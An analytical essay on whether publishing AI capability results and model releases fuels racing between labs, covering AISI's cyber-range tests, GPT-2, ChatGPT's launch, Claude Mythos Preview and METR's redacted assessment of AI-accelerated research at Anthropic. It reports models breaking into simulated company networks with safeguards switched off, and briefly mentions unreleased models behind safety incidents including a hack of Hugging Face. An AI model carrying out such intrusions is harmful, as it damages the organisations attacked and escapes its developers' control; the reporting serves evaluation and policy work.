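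The evidence that researchers withhold information and ideas is anecdotal. When ARC Evals described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it left out transcripts, details of the agents and detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses, and Christiano wanted it to share more in future. Janus and the Prague group also kept ideas to themselves. Soares has argued that there are reasons to keep even interpretability research, the study of how models work inside, private, though he left open whether those reasons were decisive. A commenter on Christiano's post recalled that some safety researchers had expected programs like AgentGPT, an early agent, while many others were surprised. The commenter suspected that secrecy had contributed to the surprise, but still favoured keeping most such policies for now.

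These stories show that some people stay quiet, but not how much useful knowledge they withhold. That would be hard to measure, because findings that nobody wrote up leave no record.

### Publishing a break-in

Government evaluators now publish much of what Christiano wanted people to know. In December 2026, AISI released results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing whether a model can break in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, although AISI hadn't deliberately left a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, AISI had announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

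The result is both a warning to network defenders and a government statement that OpenAI's models are extremely capable. AISI hadn't yet tested other companies' newest models on the range, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead, but a customer could easily read it that way. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does caution in its abstract that the models' cyber safeguards were switched off, so the results don't reflect what the public can do with them.

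The press coverage was livelier. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the models "blew through" the tests at the first attempt, and The Next Web used the phrase in the title of an article, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours come from a single run, and the median was 15.4 hours. The article gives both figures and mentions the disabled safeguards, so a careful reader would not be misled. It works as an advertisement for the model, but it also reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

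De Zoete added that AISI had expected the range to last much longer. This supports Christiano's claim that people underestimate AI, since even the institute that built the test did so.

AISI says it does this work because policymakers, industry leaders and the public increasingly need to understand how fast AI is developing and what it could do to society. That is a reason to inform people, but it doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the encouragement to rivals. AISI already consults the Centre and could have briefed it privately, but the Centre would then find it harder to persuade thousands of companies to spend money on defences, because it couldn't show them the evidence. The UK government also cites AISI's evaluations in *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study about using frontier models for cyber defence across the public sector. This gives some support to Christiano's view that evidence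 about capabilities influences policy, although AISI is part of one of the departments behind the project.

### Results as a league table

Evaluators can choose how easy their reports make it to compare models. In 2023 a commenter on Christiano's post worried that companies would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. One of the evaluators replied that the team had reported how many agents completed each task, which also made models harder to compare.

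Evaluators have largely given this up. ARC Evals, now the independent organisation METR, publishes time horizons for named models. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. AISI uses similar measures for cyber tasks. It warns that they predict performance only roughly, because models struggle with some quick tasks and easily finish some long ones, but it values them for showing trends. These measures also make it very easy to see which developer is ahead. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* presented an AISI evaluation as a draw between OpenAI and Anthropic.

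The comparison can also be between countries. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) when it came out in June. It was about as good overall as an American model from December 2025, and about as good at cyber tasks as one from February 2026. AISI has found that open-weight models are closer to the frontier than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. Defenders need these figures to know how soon an ability will be available to everybody. But each developer can also learn from them how close its rivals are, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

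### When alarm becomes ambition

Christiano's argument depends on governments responding to capabilities with caution. They might instead decide that they must get such a powerful technology before anyone else does, as the United States did after Sputnik. An official who learns that a model can break into a well-defended network may want tighter controls on such models, or a better one for the intelligence services. Cotra's survey doesn't show which is more likely, because it collected specialists' overall judgements and didn't test how officials or the public react.

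Secrecy doesn't remove this danger. Intelligence and military officials are likely to get private briefings anyway, and it is their job to think about rivals. If the public hears nothing, those officials face less pressure to consider anything except winning. Evaluators can reduce the risk by choosing what to compare. AISI's main result on Zero Energy tests a model against a network, so readers will naturally ask how to improve the network, whereas CAISI's compares a Chinese model with American ones, so they will naturally ask how to stay ahead.

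### Warnings that come early

Speaking openly about future dangers can also make later warnings less persuasive if the dangers are slow to arrive. In 2023, after many prominent scientists and company leaders had signed warnings about extinction, some people who shared their concern feared that the campaign had succeeded too soon. If AI capable of such harm was still decades away, by 2028 the public would have seen plenty of benefits and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe, and the politicians who had spoken up would look foolish. Those politicians would be harder to persuade again just as the risk was becoming serious. The suggested remedy was to say clearly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and to work with researchers who study AI's present harms, since in the meantime those researchers would seem to have been right.

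The obvious reply is that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so the warnings would seem more reasonable every year. Progress in 2026 supports this reply. But people may also get used to a product that is impressive and seems harmless. Someone who has relied on an AI assistant for years without trouble has a natural reason to think the critics were exaggerating.

Campaigners have made this worse by proposing strict rules for models that turned out to be safe enough. In 2023 the think tank The Future Society recommended outside audits, and a commitment to pause development or withdraw a model if necessary, for a class of models starting at 10^23 training operations. Companies had already released models above that limit. Opponents of regulation rarely distinguish a precaution like this from a prediction of disaster.

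A report on what a model can do today is less likely to look like a false alarm than a forecast is, because other people can check it, but it can still look like one. If safeguards and human defenders prevent real attacks like the ones on Zero Energy, some managers will conclude that AISI exaggerated. AISI can then point out that it said from the start that the safeguards were off, which will help most with people who read past the headline.

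## How AI companies have timed and announced their models

Many people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI showed off the model's writing in a post, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, but released only a version less than a tenth of the size because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

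Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making its results hard to reproduce. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University thought GPT-2 was ordinary work for the field, so withholding it would achieve little. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Some developers also staged their releases, but two researchers from Brown University published their own full-sized version that month, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which would be expected whether the precaution had worked or been unnecessary.

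OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it was worried about misuse rather than racing, so the case is a poor test of whether restraint slows rivals. OpenAI also publicised the result, and its warning probably made GPT-2 more famous than a routine release would have.

### Claude waits and ChatGPT doesn't

Anthropic came closer to following the norm against racing three years later. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. It also tried to be careful about demonstrating capabilities, even when it didn't publish its methods. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

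Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel (2023) reported in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that rumours of an unreleased Anthropic chatbot had reached OpenAI, whose leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. If this account is right, the model Anthropic held back to avoid a race helped start one. OpenAI didn't know what Anthropic had built or when it would be released, and it assumed the worst, as American planners did about Soviet missiles.

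OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, without heavy promotion. Developers could already use closely related models, but within two months ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users. Google had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, from the public, partly for fear of damaging its reputation. According to Nico Grant and Cade Metz of The New York Times, Google's management responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red". Grant later reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023. Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

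A model release can change a rival's plans within weeks and make the rival less cautious. Google feared that ChatGPT would draw users away from its search engine, a threat that a paper about a safety experiment doesn't pose.

Anthropic might have launched the first hugely popular chatbot if it had released Claude sooner. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also acknowledged that being ahead speeds up the field.

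Anthropic's restraint ended in March 2024, when it launched Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its competitors on most common benchmarks. Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, the impression that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Anthropic never made this a firm public commitment, but some people in AI safety felt that it had broken its word.

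### GPT-4 and the forecasters

According to the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong track records before it released GPT-4. It asked them how the timing of the release, the communications strategy and the way it sold the model might affect "acceleration risk". OpenAI used this term for a race that lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner.

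The forecasters predicted that delaying a further six months and communicating more quietly than for GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. But OpenAI said it had learned from recent deployments that quiet communications can have a limited effect, especially when people can easily try a new ability for themselves. That description fits ChatGPT, though OpenAI didn't name it.

The system card doesn't give the size of the predicted effects, so readers can't weigh the benefits of a six-month delay against its drawbacks. OpenAI also described its method of forecasting acceleration as experimental. Still, this is rare evidence that an AI company treated cutting publicity as a way to reduce racing.

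OpenAI had already spent eight months on safety work, partly, it said, because of concerns about acceleration, but it didn't wait another six months. On 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic launched Claude, OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a livestreamed demonstration and a list of companies already using the model. Microsoft revealed that its new Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 all along. There was no clear sign that OpenAI had tried to follow the advice about quieter communications.

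OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told James Vincent of The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition.

### DeepMind keeps its head down

A few weeks after the GPT-4 launch, Nate Soares, writing as So8res, praised DeepMind for avoiding hype. He thought the company had led the hype about human-level AI from about 2013 to 2016 and then stepped back, and that it could have made much more noise about AlphaStar, its program for playing StarCraft II. Staying quiet probably hurt DeepMind's position in the race, but Soares considered it good for society.

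Soares admitted that he was guessing at DeepMind's intentions. He noted that DeepMind worked less on large language models and that its results may simply have been harder to hype. He also regretted that DeepMind had published Chinchilla, a 2022 study showing that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Every rival could use that finding to get a better model for the same money. Publishing a finding like that may speed up competitors far more than making headlines does.

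DeepMind did later become more secretive. In 2025 Melissa Heikkilä of the Financial Times reported that it was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive edge. That reason is less admirable, but from outside the delays look much the same as the behaviour Soares had praised.

### The dispute over *Decoding Intentions*

In October 2023 *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for a Georgetown University research centre, proposed using costly signals to judge whether restraint in AI is sincere. A costly signal is a statement or action that will make the sender lose something, such as money or reputation, if they don't mean it. The paper argued that the GPT-4 system card signalled OpenAI's concern for safety, but that ChatGPT's earlier release had overshadowed this signal. Anthropic, by contrast, had delayed Claude until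 another company had a similar product. The paper described the delay as a costly signal of Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have spurred.

According to Cade Metz and colleagues at The New York Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Toner, a board member, that the paper could hurt the company, which was then under federal investigation. He wrote to colleagues that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." Toner defended the paper as academic work. Altman doesn't seem to have disputed the paper's contrast between the two companies. The board, including Toner, dismissed him that November, though it gave other reasons and he soon returned.

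The paper may have been too generous to Anthropic. The delay could work as a signal only if others knew about it, and Anthropic didn't explain it publicly until March 2023, six days before launching Claude, so it can't have reassured OpenAI in 2022. By the time Anthropic gave the explanation, it was also good publicity for a new product. Waiting carried a real commercial risk, so the decision to wait is better evidence of sincerity than the explanation.

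### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to help them find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

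Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling the shelter. His company, OpenAI, was a direct competitor and had made a similar announcement about GPT-2. It also offered its own cyber model to vetted defenders about a week after Project Glasswing began.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was better supported by evidence than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. AISI's tests independently confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at breaking into networks, so Anthropic's basic claim meets the accuracy rule, regardless of how the announcement affected sales.

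Anthropic's announcement raises a separate concern about racing, because it told every competitor what such a model could do, even though Anthropic kept the model itself from most customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it in AISI's cyber tests. OpenAI was probably already working toward that capability, but limiting access to Anthropic's model clearly didn't delay OpenAI for long. Anthropic's stated aim was to give defenders a head start, and it couldn't have asked dozens of organisations to repair their software without telling them why.

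### The redacted assessment

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was also withholding evidence about how fast it was improving its models. It had invited METR, an independent evaluator, to study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

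Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes data on each stage of training, scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders have to take that conclusion largely on trust, although it matters a great deal for planning the next few years.

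They also can't easily settle how much of the speed-up is due to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disputes METR's estimate of 80% and puts AI's share below half. He reasons that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. In one of his models, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its compute to match, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only about 1.46. Checking whether Anthropic's compute actually grew at the same rate as its effective labour would require the company's internal records.

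Redaction can also hide understatement. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning.

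In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had argued that "the public needs more information" and shared figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic can sincerely hold that view and still make the redactions, since a company can publish summary figures while protecting its methods. But the redactions mean that Anthropic decides which evidence the public sees.

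The redactions only partly guard against racing. They may stop a rival from copying a training method, but every rival still learned that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, and that alone could persuade a nervous company to speed up.

### Models that stay inside

Some employees would go further and keep the strongest models from the public. Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their best internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described debates about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

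Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This is true but incomplete. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. A developer can also use an internal model to build its successor, so withholding the model from customers may do little to slow the developer.

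Companies have also publicised results from models they had not released. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI publicised an unreleased model's proofs for hundreds of mathematics problems. Rivals learned that such models were possible, but outside researchers could not test them.

Companies can withhold models from testers as well as customers. Brendan Ruberry reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

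A month after METR's report, Anthropic voluntarily released internal data on its pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss and proposed that each company commit not to cross agreed limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

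Kaplan noted that companies rarely share this kind of data. A competitor could use the curve to judge how far ahead or behind it is. Anthropic evidently judged that sharing the data was worth the risk. Whether this slows anyone down depends on the companies agreeing to limits, and Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing those limits on loss. One is that loss doesn't measure the effects of later training, when models learn to write code and solve science problems.

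### Who gains from restraint

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors evidently didn't expect caution to cost them much. The delay was short, and Hugo Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it didn't affect the models Anthropic was already selling. But the rise may have had nothing to do with safety, because rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

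Anthropic can profit from almost any decision about publicity, because staying silent protects its methods and warning of danger advertises its models' power to customers. A general slowdown would also help preserve its lead. After Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Dave Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the call, which they would have had little reason to do if the plan helped only Anthropic.

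Amodei (2026) complained in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that warning about AI gets Anthropic accused of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. The accusation is too easy to make, since it fits a sincere company as well as a cynical one. Anthropic's explanation of its redactions also fits either kind of company, so outsiders can learn more from what a company gives up. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, which is a real sacrifice if they stay there. Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, and Anthropic is starting with a 14-day trial.

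A committee of British MPs had asked Anthropic for the full METR report. On 4 December Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused, saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Rivals would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked, so the danger of accelerating them is a much weaker reason to withhold the material from the committee than from the public.
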